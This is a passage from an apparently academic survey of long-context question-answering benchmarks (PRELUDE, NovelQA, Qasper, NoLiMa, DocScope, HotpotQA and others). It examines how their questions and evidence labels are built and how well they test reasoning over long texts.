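Yu and colleagues report that 88% of the items require evidence from several parts of the book. This is the share of items that the annotators did not mark as local contradictions (701 of 795), and it includes all 434 backstories that fit. In principle, confirming that a backstory fits means checking everything the book tells about the character, but a model that looks for contradictions carelessly, or not at all, will also answer "consistent" and be right. The remaining 267 items, a third of the set,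 contradict the book as a whole, and a right answer on these is better evidence of broad reading. Some of them still require only a general impression of the book, as when a backstory includes magic and the book is a realistic historical novel.

With only two possible answers, models can often be right for bad reasons, so Yu and colleagues checked reasoning as well as answers. Three new readers answered 100 items. On average, they chose the right answer on 82% of them and also reasoned correctly on 79%. The researchers then checked the best model runs by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 69% right answers over three runs, but its best run had sound reasoning on only 43% of the items. A system that reasoned correctly about 43 items and guessed at random on the other 57 would get about 71 right on average, so sound reasoning on 43 items plus guessing would be enough to explain the model's lead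 over chance.

Gemini 2.5 Pro gave these answers without the book. When the researchers gave it 20,000 tokens of retrieved passages, its accuracy fell to 63%. They did not test any model with a whole book in its context, so the published scores depend on memory and retrieval and don't measure how well a model reasons over a complete novel. The backstories are new, so a model can't recall the answer, but it can still recall the plot of a famous book and reason from that.

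The readers' score of 82% is also closer to chance than NoCha's 97%. Some items depend on interpretation. In one, the backstory implies that a martial artist is still active at about 120. Other characters in that novel fight past 100, and the annotators struggled to agree on whether 120 is too old.

### Templates for questions that readers might not think of

The annotators for *NovelQA* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2025), mostly students of English literature, chose novels they already knew and wrote 20 to 30 questions on each. They wrote about half of the questions by filling names and events into templates. The researchers designed the templates after testing several language models, which tended to fail on information spread over many chapters and on details that don't matter to the main theme. For the other half, the annotators asked whatever difficult questions they liked. The annotators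 backed every answer with excerpts from the novel or with their own reasoning steps. Three of the researchers checked the questions and kept 79.4% of them.

In NovelQA, 43% of the questions are single-hop, which means that one fact is enough to answer them, and 22% ask about small details. The other 35% are multi-hop, which means that they require combining two or more facts. More than half of the multi-hop questions (463 of 807) are in the "times" category, which covers how often something happens, so a model's multi-hop score depends heavily on how well it counts. Only 64 of the 591 questions about plot are multi-hop.

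*One Thousand and One Pairs* criticises NovelQA for this, citing the question "How many times has Bran jumped off and ran?" It objects that such aggregation questions, which require counting or comparing facts from many places, involve only what the text states openly, whereas many NoCha claims depend on what a reader has to infer. That distinction is fair, but counting questions also have an advantage, because a model that misses one occurrence gets the wrong total, and no single sentence is likely to state the correct total.

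NovelQA also shows how much answer options help. Wang and colleagues asked the same questions with four options and with none. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model they tested, scored 77.9% with options and 62.3% without. GPT-4's score fell further, from 71.8% to 46.9%. For people who knew the novels, the score fell only from 97% to 90%.

### When the human testers fail too

On QuALITY, NoCha and NovelQA, people who had read the text answered at least 90% of the questions correctly. This shows benchmark builders that the questions have clear answers and that a model's errors come from the model rather than from flawed questions. On AA-LCR, individual testers typically answered only 40% to 60% of the questions correctly at the first attempt, according to Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that evaluates AI models.

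Undergraduates from various subjects wrote the questions for Artificial Analysis's benchmark, which cover 30 sets of documents. Each question had to draw on more than one document, and its answer had to be inferred from several pieces of information rather than stated in any of them. The writers could test drafts on three models that were weaker than the best available at the time, and had to write questions that these models failed. Artificial Analysis withheld the leading models so that writers could not tailor questions to the weaknesses of one of them. This procedure still selects for whatever made the three models fail, which may be arithmetic or long tables as well as reasoning across documents.

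The low human scores could mean that the questions are hard or that the answers are wrong. The company offers two reasons to believe the answers. Testers largely agreed with the correct answers when they saw them, and at least one tester had solved every question without help. The agreement is weaker evidence than the independent solution, because people who already have an answer tend to look for passages that support it rather than ones that contradict it. But a single independent solution can't rule out another defensible answer.

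At the launch in August 2025, OpenAI's o3 led with 69%, followed by Grok 4 with 68% and a Qwen3 model with 67%. There are only 100 questions, so each model was about one question ahead of the next. All three scored higher than the testers typically did at the first attempt, so human performance isn't an upper limit here. The testers' difficulty also doesn't show that the questions take many steps of reasoning, because 63 of the questions concern company documents, where a person may fail from tiredness after searching 100,000 tokens of reports for the right figures.

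### What it costs to use people who have read the text

QuALITY cost $9.10 per question, including the ones that failed the checks, or about $61,000 for the finished set. NoCha's 1,001 pairs cost $3,330, although its novels are about 25 times as long as QuALITY's articles. NoCha cost less largely because its annotators had already read the novels for pleasure. An average novel in the set takes about six and a half hours to read at 250 words a minute. Paying one person per book $18 an hour to read it, the low end of what the annotators earned, would have added nearly $8,000.

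Relying on books that annotators have already read limits the number of texts and makes the selection depend on the annotators' tastes. On NoCha, the six commercial models averaged 56.4% on historical novels and 38.8% on fantasy and science fiction, so annotators who read more fantasy would probably have produced a harder benchmark. A model also tends to get questions about the same book right or wrong together, for instance when it misunderstands a major character. PRELUDE's 795 items come from only 13 books, so its scores are less certain than they would be with 795 independent items.

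People who write from memory are also likely to ask about what they remember best. Summaries tend to preserve the same events, so these benchmarks may share some of NarrativeQA's bias towards the main plot. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4o either retrieved passages from a book or summaries of its parts, with the same length limit. The model did better with summaries on NarrativeQA and on the public part of NoCha (73.8% against 68.3%), but slightly worse with them on PRELUDE (59% against 61%). This fits the idea that readers write claims about prominent events, but the evidence is weak. GPT-4o got 80.2% of the same NoCha claims right with no text at all, so both kinds of text may have distracted it from what it already knew.

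## What changes when the question writers do not know the answer?

The question writers for QuALITY, NoCha and NovelQA had read the text and knew the answers. Such writers tend to reuse words from the passage that holds the answer, so a model can find the passage by matching words. NarrativeQA tried to prevent this by showing its question writers only summaries. Another way is to collect questions from people who don't yet know the answer. Researchers call these information-seeking questions.

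### Questions from people who have read only the abstract

Dasigi, Lo and colleagues (2021) took this approach in *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers*. Their dataset, Qasper, has 5,049 questions about 1,585 natural language processing papers. The papers are short by today's standards; the 20 that An and colleagues reused in L-Eval average about 5,000 tokens.

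The 25 question writers were graduate students and freelancers who regularly read such papers. They could search for papers on a subject that interested them, but they saw only the title and abstract. For each paper, they could write any number of questions that the abstract did not answer but the rest of the paper probably would. They had not seen 94% of the abstracts before. Dasigi and colleagues paid them by the hour, so writing many quick questions did not earn them more.

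A separate group of 51 practitioners answered the questions using the full paper. They first decided whether the paper answered the question. If it did, they marked the smallest set of paragraphs, tables or figures that contained the answer. They then copied the answer from the text, wrote it in their own words, or put "yes" or "no".

*Detect, Retrieve, Comprehend* (2022) counts 7,993 answers in the finished set: 4,142 copied from the paper, 1,931 in the annotator's own words, 1,110 yes or no, and 810 "unanswerable". The unanswerable share, about 10%, is a share of answers rather than questions, and 44% of the questions have more than one answer. Unanswerable questions arise here unplanned, because a person who asks "What language are the captions in?" after reading an abstract can't know that the paper never mentions it.

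With this method, nobody knows the right answer at the start, so the reference answers can be wrong. When several people answered the same question, they agreed 90% of the time on whether the paper answered it. But when Dasigi and colleagues checked about 270 answers to 100 questions, they judged only 76% of them correct. They compare a system's answer with every reference answer and count the best match. This helps because 98% of those 100 questions had at least one correct reference answer, but it also lets a model earn points by matching an incorrect one.

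### How much reading the questions take

Word matching does badly on Qasper. Dasigi and colleagues tried a standard keyword search, which ranks paragraphs by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. They rated the chosen paragraphs from 0 to 100 on how well they matched the labelled evidence. The search scored 9.2, the best trained model 39.4 and people 71.6.

Different wording only partly explains the low score. In a sample of 200, a third of the questions, such as "What datasets do they use?", could have been asked about most papers in the field. The search fails on a question this vague because the word "datasets" may appear in dozens of paragraphs. Dasigi and colleagues also didn't run the search on comparable questions by writers who knew the answer, so the experiment can't show how much of the low score comes from the writers not knowing it.

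They also varied what the model could read. Their main system, LED-base, could take in 16,000 tokens, enough for 99% of the papers. The scores measure word overlap with the reference answers:

| System and input | Copied answers | Own-words answers | Yes/no | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LED-base, question only | 5.9 | 7.4 | 66.4 | 66.7 |
| LED-base, question and introduction | 6.6 | 3.2 | 67.3 | 78.1 |
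| LED-base, full paper | 31.0 | 15.8 | 70.3 | 26.2 |
| LED-base, labelled evidence only | 54.2 | 25.0 | – | – |
| UnifiedQA-large, labelled evidence only | 67.2 | 28.9 | – | – |
| People, full paper | 58.9 | 39.7 | 79.0 | 69.4 |

Without the paper, the model could hardly guess any of the answers that were copied from the text or written in the answerer's own words, but having the full paper added only 4 points on yes-or-no questions. The model did much better on unanswerable questions without the paper, because a model with no text should respond that it can't find the answer, and that response is correct for these questions.

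For copied answers, most of the difficulty was in finding the evidence. Given the labelled paragraphs, LED-base gained 23 points, and UnifiedQA-large, a bigger model that could not read whole papers, scored above the human figure. The human figure is an underestimate, because the researchers compared each person's answer with one reference fewer than a model's, but the result still suggests that 2021 models could handle these questions once they had the right paragraph. Answers in the annotator's own words remained harder even with the evidence. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, which penalises correct answers that are worded differently.

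Dasigi and colleagues argue that Qasper calls for complex reasoning across a paper. Their best support is that 55.5% of the answers with purely textual evidence cite more than one paragraph, while the rest cite only one. One question about a paper's baselines (the simpler systems it compares itself with) does require such reasoning, because the answer combines two facts from different sections, that the documents in the dataset come already ranked and that the baselines choose from those documents. But an answer can also cite several paragraphs just because it lists items that appear in different places.

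In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) put each Qasper paper among ten others. They compared how models scored when given all eleven papers and when given only the three paragraphs most similar to the question. On 150 answerable questions, three current open models given only the three paragraphs got 65% to 76% of the score they got with the complete papers. Some of those points must come from yes-or-no questions that a model can guess, but a large part of Qasper still seems to need very little text.

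Questions written this way also need editing if a builder lengthens the context by adding documents from the same field. The person asking has one paper in mind, so a question like "What evaluation metrics were used?" is ambiguous when the context contains eleven papers. For their experiment, Banerjee and colleagues had to add a short cue to every question, such as the first author's surname or a few words of the title.

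Natural Questions, which preceded Qasper, pairs Google searches with Wikipedia pages. The 20 pages that An and colleagues used average about 23,700 tokens, nearly five times the length of a Qasper paper. According to Dasigi and colleagues, no text prompted the questions in Natural Questions, because the builders attached the documents afterwards, and datasets like it consist mostly of general factual questions. QuAC, another predecessor, collected its questions in much the same way as Qasper but focused on entities. Dasigi and colleagues expected an abstract to prompt more specific questions, and two-thirds of the questions in their sample of 200 applied only to the paper being asked about.

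Information-seeking questions are closer to what people ask in practice, which is a good reason to use them, but they don't necessarily require reasoning. For example, a reader may want to know which datasets a paper uses, and a single sentence in the paper can answer that.

### Removing the shared words on purpose

Qasper's questions share fewer words with the source text because the people who write them do not know the answers. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) controls this overlap directly. It starts from a hidden-fact test, in which a builder inserts one sentence into a long, unrelated text and asks about it. In the usual version of this test, the question repeats words from the inserted sentence, so a model can find the sentence by matching those words.

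Each NoLiMa item uses two things that general knowledge connects, such as the Semper Opera House and the city of Dresden. The hidden sentence says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The sentence and the question share almost no words, so the model has to know where the opera house is. Some questions add a second link by asking about Saxony, the state that Dresden is in. The surrounding text consists of shuffled pieces of books, filtered to remove passages that might suggest a different answer. The researchers test the sentence at up to 26 positions for each text length.

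The project's code repository, Adobe Research's *NoLiMa*, lists results for models from 2024 and the first half of 2025. These are percentages of correct answers, and "short" means up to 1,000 tokens:

| Model | Short | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97.0 | 87.5 | 79.8 | 64.7 |
| GPT-4o | 99.3 | 89.2 | 69.7 | 56.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without thinking | 94.4 | 68.2 | 48.4 | – |
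| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3 | 72.1 | 42.7 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.6 | 61.7 | 29.8 | – |

Ten of the 12 models in the original study scored less than half as well at 32,000 tokens as on short texts. Models that reason at length before answering did better, but not uniformly. On the ten pairs that were hardest for earlier models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored about 58% at 32,000 tokens, while o4-mini scored 11.7%. All three had scored above 99% on short texts.

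The strongest models have since come close to solving at least part of NoLiMa. Banerjee and colleagues adapted two of its groups of facts and tested models on texts of up to a million characters, or over 200,000 tokens. GPT-5 correctly answered every question with one link at every length, and between 87.5% and 100% of those with two. Small models still do badly. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B's score fell from 30.6% at 4,000 tokens to 4.0% at 32,000, although on another question-answering task it fell only from 85.2% to 75.4%.

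### Wording, knowledge and inference

A question can share no words with its evidence for several reasons, only some of which make it a test of reasoning. For example, a question might ask who sent the anonymous letters to the mayor. If the novel says that Odile "had been posting unsigned notes to the town hall all winter", answering only requires recognising the same event in other words. If it says that the letters were on the back of prescription forms, answering requires knowing that a pharmacist would have those. If it gives only the two passages about the broken R, answering requires drawing a conclusion from them.

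NoLiMa combines these demands. Its hidden sentence uses different words from the question, so the model has to supply a fact that the text doesn't contain and make the small inference that someone who lives beside the opera house has been in the city. A model that scores 97% on short texts has the knowledge and can make the inference, so its failures on longer texts must have something to do with length.

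Modarressi and colleagues also asked about the hidden fact directly, using the same words as the text, and models did much better on long texts. These direct questions remove the different wording, the outside knowledge and the inference together, so the comparison can't show which of them matters. They also tried adding an irrelevant sentence that contained the question's key word, and scores fell further. Matching words evidently draw models towards a passage whether or not it contains the answer.

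Banerjee and colleagues' results allow a finer comparison. In one of their items, the hidden sentence says that Stuart has been vegan for years. The one-link question asks who can't eat fish-based meals, and the two-link question asks who can't eat brandade, a dish made with fish. Neither question shares a key word with the sentence, but the second requires an extra piece of knowledge. The other group works the same way with milk and cappuccino. The table gives correct answers out of 16:

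| Model | One link, 10,000 characters | Two links, 10,000 characters | One link, 1 million characters | Two links, 1 million characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16 | 11 | 16 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 | 16 | 16 | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

The two Gemini models fail in different ways. Gemini 2.5 Flash gets every two-link question right in the short text, so it must have learned what brandade is. It can also find the sentence about the vegan in the long text when the question mentions fish. It usually fails only when the text is long and the question doesn't mention fish, so the extra link seems to make the sentence harder to find. Gemini 3 Flash misses five of the two-link questions even in a text of a few pages and does no worse in longer texts, so its trouble is with the link itself. The counts are small and all 16 cases rest on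 the same two facts, so the pattern may not hold for other knowledge.

In a further version, Banerjee and colleagues added a second sentence to the text that states the missing fact. GLM-5.2 then answered 79% of the questions correctly, clearly more than without it. The gain may not come only from the supplied fact, because the added sentence has to name the dish, which also gives the model a word from the question to match.

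*Beyond Reward Engineering* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to varying only the wording. In one of its datasets, a hidden sentence says that Alice loves the texture of salmon, and the question asks who enjoys eating fish. Other sentences say similar things about people and vegetables. It is common knowledge that salmon is a fish, so a wrong answer is unlikely to come from ignorance. But Xu and colleagues built these items to train models. If other developers do the same, a higher score on NoLiMa may partly reflect practice on this kind of puzzle.

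Outside knowledge also matters in natural questions. Dasigi and colleagues examined 55 of their model's worst answers on Qasper and blamed 13 on a lack of knowledge of the field. In one case, the model named Freebase, which is a database, when asked which systems a paper compared its own with. That question might be easier for an expert than for a careful reader from another field, even though both have the same text.

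Removing the shared words makes the retrieval test harder to pass. For the two-link questions, Banerjee and colleagues' search tool had to return more than 200,000 of a million characters to cover the hidden sentences. But the evidence for each question is still one sentence, with a scope close to zero and no dispersion.

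## What do evidence labels show, and how can they be checked?

NoLiMa inserts the evidence for each question into the text, so its location is known. In a novel or an annual report, where the evidence is already part of the text, someone has to find and label it. The evidence-only test depends on these labels, and so does any estimate of how much of the text a question needs.

### Who marks the evidence, and in what units

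HotpotQA labels single sentences as evidence, and Qasper labels paragraphs, tables and figures. Benchmarks built on PDF files usually label pages, sometimes with a quotation or a box around part of the page. A page number is easy to compare with a model's answer, but a page of an annual report may hold three tables, and the page number doesn't identify which one contains the evidence.

The labeller may be the person who wrote the question. In *SciDocBench* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the writers of the 124 questions about scientific papers recorded where the evidence for each one was, and a second person checked that the question could be answered. A writer's label records what the question came from, so it can omit a passage like the brother's remark in the novel with the anonymous letters. In Qasper, the person who answers the question marks the evidence, so the label records what one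 reader found sufficient. A model can also do the labelling, as in HMARS. This takes little human work, but any evidence the model missed when it wrote the question will also be missing from the label.

### Sufficient, necessary and unique

A good label can have three separate properties, and each has its own test:

| Property | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | The answer follows from the labelled text | Give a reader only the labelled text |
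| Necessary | Without the labelled text, nobody can answer from the rest | Give a reader the full text with all labelled passages removed |
| Unique | No other passages would do instead | Remove the labelled passages from the full text one at a time |

Sufficiency is quick to check, since a person can read the 300 tokens of the two typewriter passages in about a minute. To establish necessity, someone has to confirm that nothing in the other 99,700 tokens gives the answer. A model can do this reading, but it may overlook a passage. It may also answer from memory after the evidence is removed, so the builder needs its closed-book result too.

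Suppose the builder has cut the brother's remark but missed a passage around token 12,000, where Odile types a bill for the mayor and every capital R lacks its right leg. The evidence label still lists the letters at token 9,000 and the typed parcel label at token 83,000. It is sufficient, and it is necessary as a whole, because a reader who loses both passages still has the bill but doesn't know what the letters looked like. But a reader who loses only the passage at 83,000 can use the bill instead, so that passage is unnecessary and the evidence label is not unique.

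This is why the test for uniqueness removes one passage at a time. If the labelled passages are enough to answer the question, and removing any one of them from the text makes it unanswerable, then any set of passages that answers the question must include all the labelled ones.

The bill makes the item easier than its label suggests. The labelled passages are 74,000 tokens apart, but a model that uses the bill only has to connect passages 3,000 tokens apart. The bill also affects how a benchmark scores evidence. Many benchmarks ask the model to list its evidence and then compute recall, the share of labelled passages that it listed, and precision, the share of its listed passages that are in the label. Three readers who all name Odile for good reasons would score as follows:

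| Passages listed | Label has 9,000 and 83,000 | Label has all three |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 and 83,000 | recall 100%, precision 100% | recall 67%, precision 100% |
| 9,000 and 12,000 | recall 50%, precision 50% | recall 67%, precision 100% |
| All three | recall 100%, precision 67% | recall 100%, precision 100% |

Labelling every relevant passage prevents the loss of precision, but then anyone who lists only one of two passages stating the same fact loses recall. To score all three fairly, the builder would have to record that either pair is enough.

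### ERASER's two measures

Much of the practice of keeping only the evidence, or removing it, comes from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), which adapted it from earlier work. *ERASER* combines seven datasets in which people marked the text that supports each answer. The model being tested gives an answer and selects snippets to support it. In the formulas below, x is the full text, r is the snippets, and m is the probability that the model gives to the answer it chose when given the full text.

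sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

Suppose a model gives "Odile Marsh" a probability of 0.90 with the whole novel, 0.85 with only the snippets, and 0.30 with the snippets removed. The snippets' sufficiency is then 0.05 (0.90 − 0.85) and their comprehensiveness is 0.60 (0.90 − 0.30). Lower sufficiency and higher comprehensiveness are better.

Both measures describe what a model relies on, which can differ from what the text supports. If removing the snippets lowered the probability only to 0.88, the model might have ignored them or found the same fact elsewhere. The human labels were generally sufficient but often left out further evidence, so for three datasets DeYoung and colleagues had people mark all the evidence in at least part of the test set.

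People don't all mark the same text as evidence. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, three annotators each marked 199 documents. The average annotator had a recall of 73% and a precision of 65% against the words the majority marked, even though each annotator's own vote counted towards that majority. So a model that scores 70% on such labels may be doing as well as a person.

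Developers can also inflate the two measures. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports an experiment that added an algorithm to models to raise their scores. On a dataset of medical trial reports, comprehensiveness for randomly chosen words rose from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's score on the task stayed at 58.2. Random words explain nothing about an answer, so a high value is weak evidence when a model's developer had a reason to aim for it.

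### Telling a failed search from failed reasoning

An evaluator can compare each item's result on the evidence-only test with its result on the full text. Here are invented results for two models on 100 items:

| Result on an item | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 57 | 52 |
| Right only with the evidence alone | 33 | 10 |
| Right only with the full text | 3 | 6 |
| Wrong both times | 7 | 32 |

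With the full text, the models score almost the same, 60 for Model A and 58 for Model B, but with the evidence alone they score 90 and 62. Model A can usually draw the conclusion once it has the right passages, so its main weakness is finding them. Model B often fails even when given those passages, so a better search tool would help it little.

The evaluator should reread the items that a model got right only with the full text, since the label may lack a passage that the model used. An insufficient label can also cause a failure in the bottom row, so a person should confirm that the labels are sufficient before blaming the model's reasoning.

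### Where model-drafted evidence and expert labels differ

*XL-DocBench* (2026) has 1,519 questions about annual reports, regulations, clinical guidelines and other professional documents, which have a median length of 211 pages. The builders first turn each document into a tree of chapters, sections and pages, with summaries of the larger parts. A language model then takes several branches, such as chapters 2, 7 and 9, and writes a question meant to require all of them. A judge model tries the question with each branch removed in turn, and the question is kept only if it is unanswerable every time.

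This resembles the one-at-a-time test for uniqueness, but the judge receives only the other selected branches, not the rest of the document. If chapter 4 repeats the fact from chapter 7, the question still passes. The paper states that the check does not prove the evidence is minimal and can't identify the final pages.

To verify the candidate questions, 194 experts who had the full documents answered them again and marked the supporting pages and quotations. Of the 3,550 candidates, 2,104 passed, and the builders then dropped 585 of those as too easy.

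For the questions that remained, the pipeline had proposed an average of 9.13 evidence pages, while the experts marked 2.30. In 416 cases (27.4%) they marked only one page, although the model's questions were meant to need several chapters or sections. Some experts may have stopped at the first page that was enough to answer the question. Still, the gap is large enough that benchmark builders shouldn't use a model's list of evidence to measure how much text a question needs.

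*XL-DocBench* argues that without page labels it is hard to separate failures of retrieval from failures of reasoning. Its own results separate them only partly. GPT-5.4 answered 37.3% of the questions correctly from the documents' extracted text. Combined with three different search systems, it scored 44.0%, 35.0% and 32.2%. The model was the same each time, so the way a system finds and passes on pages clearly affects the score. But the main experiments never give a model only the labeled pages, so they can't show how many of the remaining errors a perfect search would fix.

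### Scoring the evidence as well as the answer

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test in *DocScope*. Their benchmark has 1,124 questions, written by Claude Opus 4.6, about 273 PDF documents that average 51 pages. For each answerable question, 13 annotators marked the evidence pages, drew boxes around the relevant regions, wrote down the facts in those regions and gave the answer.

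Four models then answered with increasing help. Giving them only the marked pages raised accuracy by 4.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 11.6 points for Qwen3-VL-235B, an open model. Pointing out the regions added little. The written facts brought the largest gain for every model. With them, Sonnet reached 92.0%, compared with 70.5% in the main test, where it had no help, and the small Ministral3-8B reached 78.6%, compared with 36.2%.

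So finding the right page was a small part of Sonnet's difficulty. Feng and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is misreading tables, charts and images. They examined about 200 errors by hand, and 76.5% of those that arose at the fact stage were misreadings. But the written facts do more than correct misreadings, because the annotators knew the question and included only the right row of the table. For a simple lookup, the fact may contain the answer. The original pages are therefore a fairer test of whether a model can reason from the evidence.

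In the main test, the models also had to cite a page and a region for every fact they used. The scoring checks regions and facts only on pages that the model found, so that one missed page doesn't count against it three times. Even so, at most 29% of any model's right answers came with complete evidence at all three levels. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that models often answer correctly without reliable support. Their detailed counts make the picture less bleak:

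| Model | Accuracy | Right answers with complete pages, regions and facts | Right answers with complete pages and facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9% | 14.0% | 58.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.0% | 17.4% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 22.6% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.7% | 29.1% | 57.5% |

Much of the shortfall comes from the boxes, because a model can read a figure correctly and still draw its box around the wrong row. Annotators also found the boxes hard to judge. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.89 on whether an answer was right, 0.61 on whether a response supported a fact and 0.53 on whether a model's boxes covered the marked region. The scoring also favours large boxes. When given only the marked pages, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 sometimes lost credit because they replaced a large box that happened to include the right row with a small one around the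 wrong row.

In the other 40% or so of right answers, the model missed a labelled page or fact, though it may sometimes have used other evidence that was just as good. To see how complete the labels were, four annotators reviewed 150 cases from three models' output. In 4 cases the label lacked a page that the answer required, and in 16 another page supported the answer equally well. Feng and colleagues don't count the 16 as omissions, because the labels are still sufficient. That is right for the evidence-only test, but a model that cites the duplicate page instead of the labelled one loses recall and precision, like the reader who relied on Odile's bill. Feng and colleagues concede that it is difficult to guarantee a unique minimal set of evidence in long documents.

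### Do the passages a model cites support its answer?

An evaluator can avoid fixed labels by checking whether a model's citations support what it wrote. *L-CiteEval* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) divided texts of up to 48,000 tokens into numbered chunks and had models put chunk numbers after each statement. A second model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, checked the citations. Citation recall is the share of sentences supported by their cited chunks taken together. For precision, a citation in a supported sentence counts if it supports the sentence by itself, or if the other citations do not support the sentence without it.

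These tests check whether the evidence the model chose is sufficient and necessary. The reader who cites the letters and the bill now gets full marks. The reader who cites all three passages gets a precision of one third, because either the bill or the parcel label can be removed without breaking the argument, so only the letters count. *LongCite* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) is more lenient. It uses GPT-4o as the judge and accepts any citation that supports part of the statement. It also records the length of the cited passages, since a model could otherwise cite the entire document every time.

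In both studies, models from 2024 often gave right answers with poor citations. Tang and colleagues grouped questions by how well GPT-4o had answered them. In the easiest group, its answers always contained the reference answer, but its citation F1, which combines recall and precision, was only 40.8 out of 100 on NarrativeQA and 66.5 on HotpotQA. On the hardest NarrativeQA questions, its answers contained only 19% of the reference wording, but its citation score was higher, at 54.9, which is possible because a passage can support a statement that doesn't answer the question. On HotpotQA, citations were worse for the hardest questions, so the relationship between answer quality and citation quality differed between the two datasets.

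Tang and colleagues also found that open models came much closer to the leading closed ones on answers than on citations. On questions about single documents, Qwen2.5-3B scored 60.3 for answers and 6.0 for citations, while GPT-4o scored 70.4 and 33.5. They infer that open models tend to answer from memory. Zhang and colleagues observed that such models often fail to write citations in the required format, which would produce the same gap even if they answered from the text. Asking the questions without the documents could help decide between these explanations.

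Asking for citations can also change the answers. When GPT-4o had to cite sentences as it wrote, its average correctness in Zhang and colleagues' tests fell from 78.2 to 69.4. Claude 3 Sonnet's average barely changed, and its HotpotQA score rose from 75.3 to 81.3. An 8-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained on 44,600 examples with citations scored 71.7 when it cited and 67.6 when it didn't. GPT-4o's drop therefore seems to come from answering in an unfamiliar way. An evaluator measuring answer quality should also run the questions without asking for citations.

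## Do multi-hop questions make a model connect facts?

A question's evidence label can list two passages even when one is enough to answer it. This is a particular problem for multi-hop questions, which are meant to make a model combine facts. Researchers have studied it mostly on HotpotQA, whose questions were much easier to answer without combining facts than its builders expected.

### Questions about two linked paragraphs

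Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) collected about 113,000 questions for *HotpotQA* from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In early trials, they gave workers arbitrary sets of paragraphs, but most sets didn't allow a sensible question that needed every paragraph. They therefore chose pairs of Wikipedia articles where one article's opening paragraph links to the other article. The worker saw both opening paragraphs, wrote a question that required both, and marked the sentences that determine the answer.

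One pair consists of the paragraph on the rock band Mother Love Bone and the paragraph on *Return to Olympus*, an album by the band Malfunkshun. The question asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of "Apple". The intended solution has two steps:

1. The Mother Love Bone paragraph reports that the frontman, Andrew Wood, died days before the scheduled release of *Apple*.
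2. The album paragraph gives Andrew Wood as the lead singer of Malfunkshun, so the answer is Malfunkshun.

The question doesn't name Wood, so a reader who follows these steps has to get his name from one paragraph and look for it in the other. Yang and colleagues call this a bridge question. But the album paragraph also says that Malfunkshun's singer was "later of Mother Love Bone" and died in 1990, so a reader who saw only that paragraph would very likely answer "Malfunkshun" without knowing anything about *Apple*.

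About a quarter of the questions are comparison questions, which workers wrote after seeing two articles from the same list, such as a list of bands. Yang and colleagues note that "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" is a poor question, because it can be answered from the Iron Maiden article alone. Answering whether the two bands come from the same country requires both articles.

In the standard version of the test, a search tool adds eight distractor paragraphs whose wording resembles the question, bringing the context to ten paragraphs. Yang and colleagues checked 100 of the evaluation questions by hand and concluded that 92 required multi-hop reasoning, 6 needed only one of the paragraphs and 2 had no answer.

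### Answering with one paragraph hidden

In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a model that can't combine paragraphs. It reads the question with each of the ten paragraphs separately, and for each it produces an answer and a score for how likely the paragraph is to contain no answer. It then returns the answer from the paragraph with the lowest no-answer score. Its F1, which measures word overlap between an answer and the reference, was 67.1 out of 100, compared with 69.8 for the best model on the public leaderboard at the time.

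People could also answer many multi-hop questions without connecting facts from two paragraphs. Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 bridge questions, each with the paragraph containing the answer and eight distractors, but without the other paragraph used to write the question. These students scored 82.1, and a separate group given all ten paragraphs scored 87.4.

To find out why, Min and colleagues sorted 100 bridge questions by what a reader needs:

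| Type | Share | How a reader can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | 27% | Only by combining both paragraphs |
| Weak distractors | 35% | From one paragraph, because no distractor offers a plausible alternative |
| Redundant evidence | 26% | From one paragraph, because part of the question already identifies the answer |
| Not composed | 8% | From one sentence that contains everything |
| Faulty | 4% | Wrong or ambiguous reference answer |

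One question with weak distractors asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve in the Congo was set up to protect. The model is supposed to learn from the reserve's paragraph that the animal is the bonobo, then find its former name, "pygmy chimpanzee", in the bonobo paragraph. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a model can find the name there without using the reserve's paragraph. Min and colleagues also cut every question down to its question word and the next four words, which reduces this one to "What is the former name". On the shortened questions, the one-paragraph model's score fell only from 67.1 to 52.1.

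The 27% in the table is far below the 92% Yang and colleagues reported. The samples differ, since Min and colleagues looked only at bridge questions here, but most of the gap probably comes from how each group judged the questions. Yang and colleagues classified the reasoning each question seemed to require, while Min and colleagues checked whether it could be answered without that reasoning. Comparison questions were harder to answer without it. On the ones that clearly require both facts, the one-paragraph model scored 54.5, close to chance.

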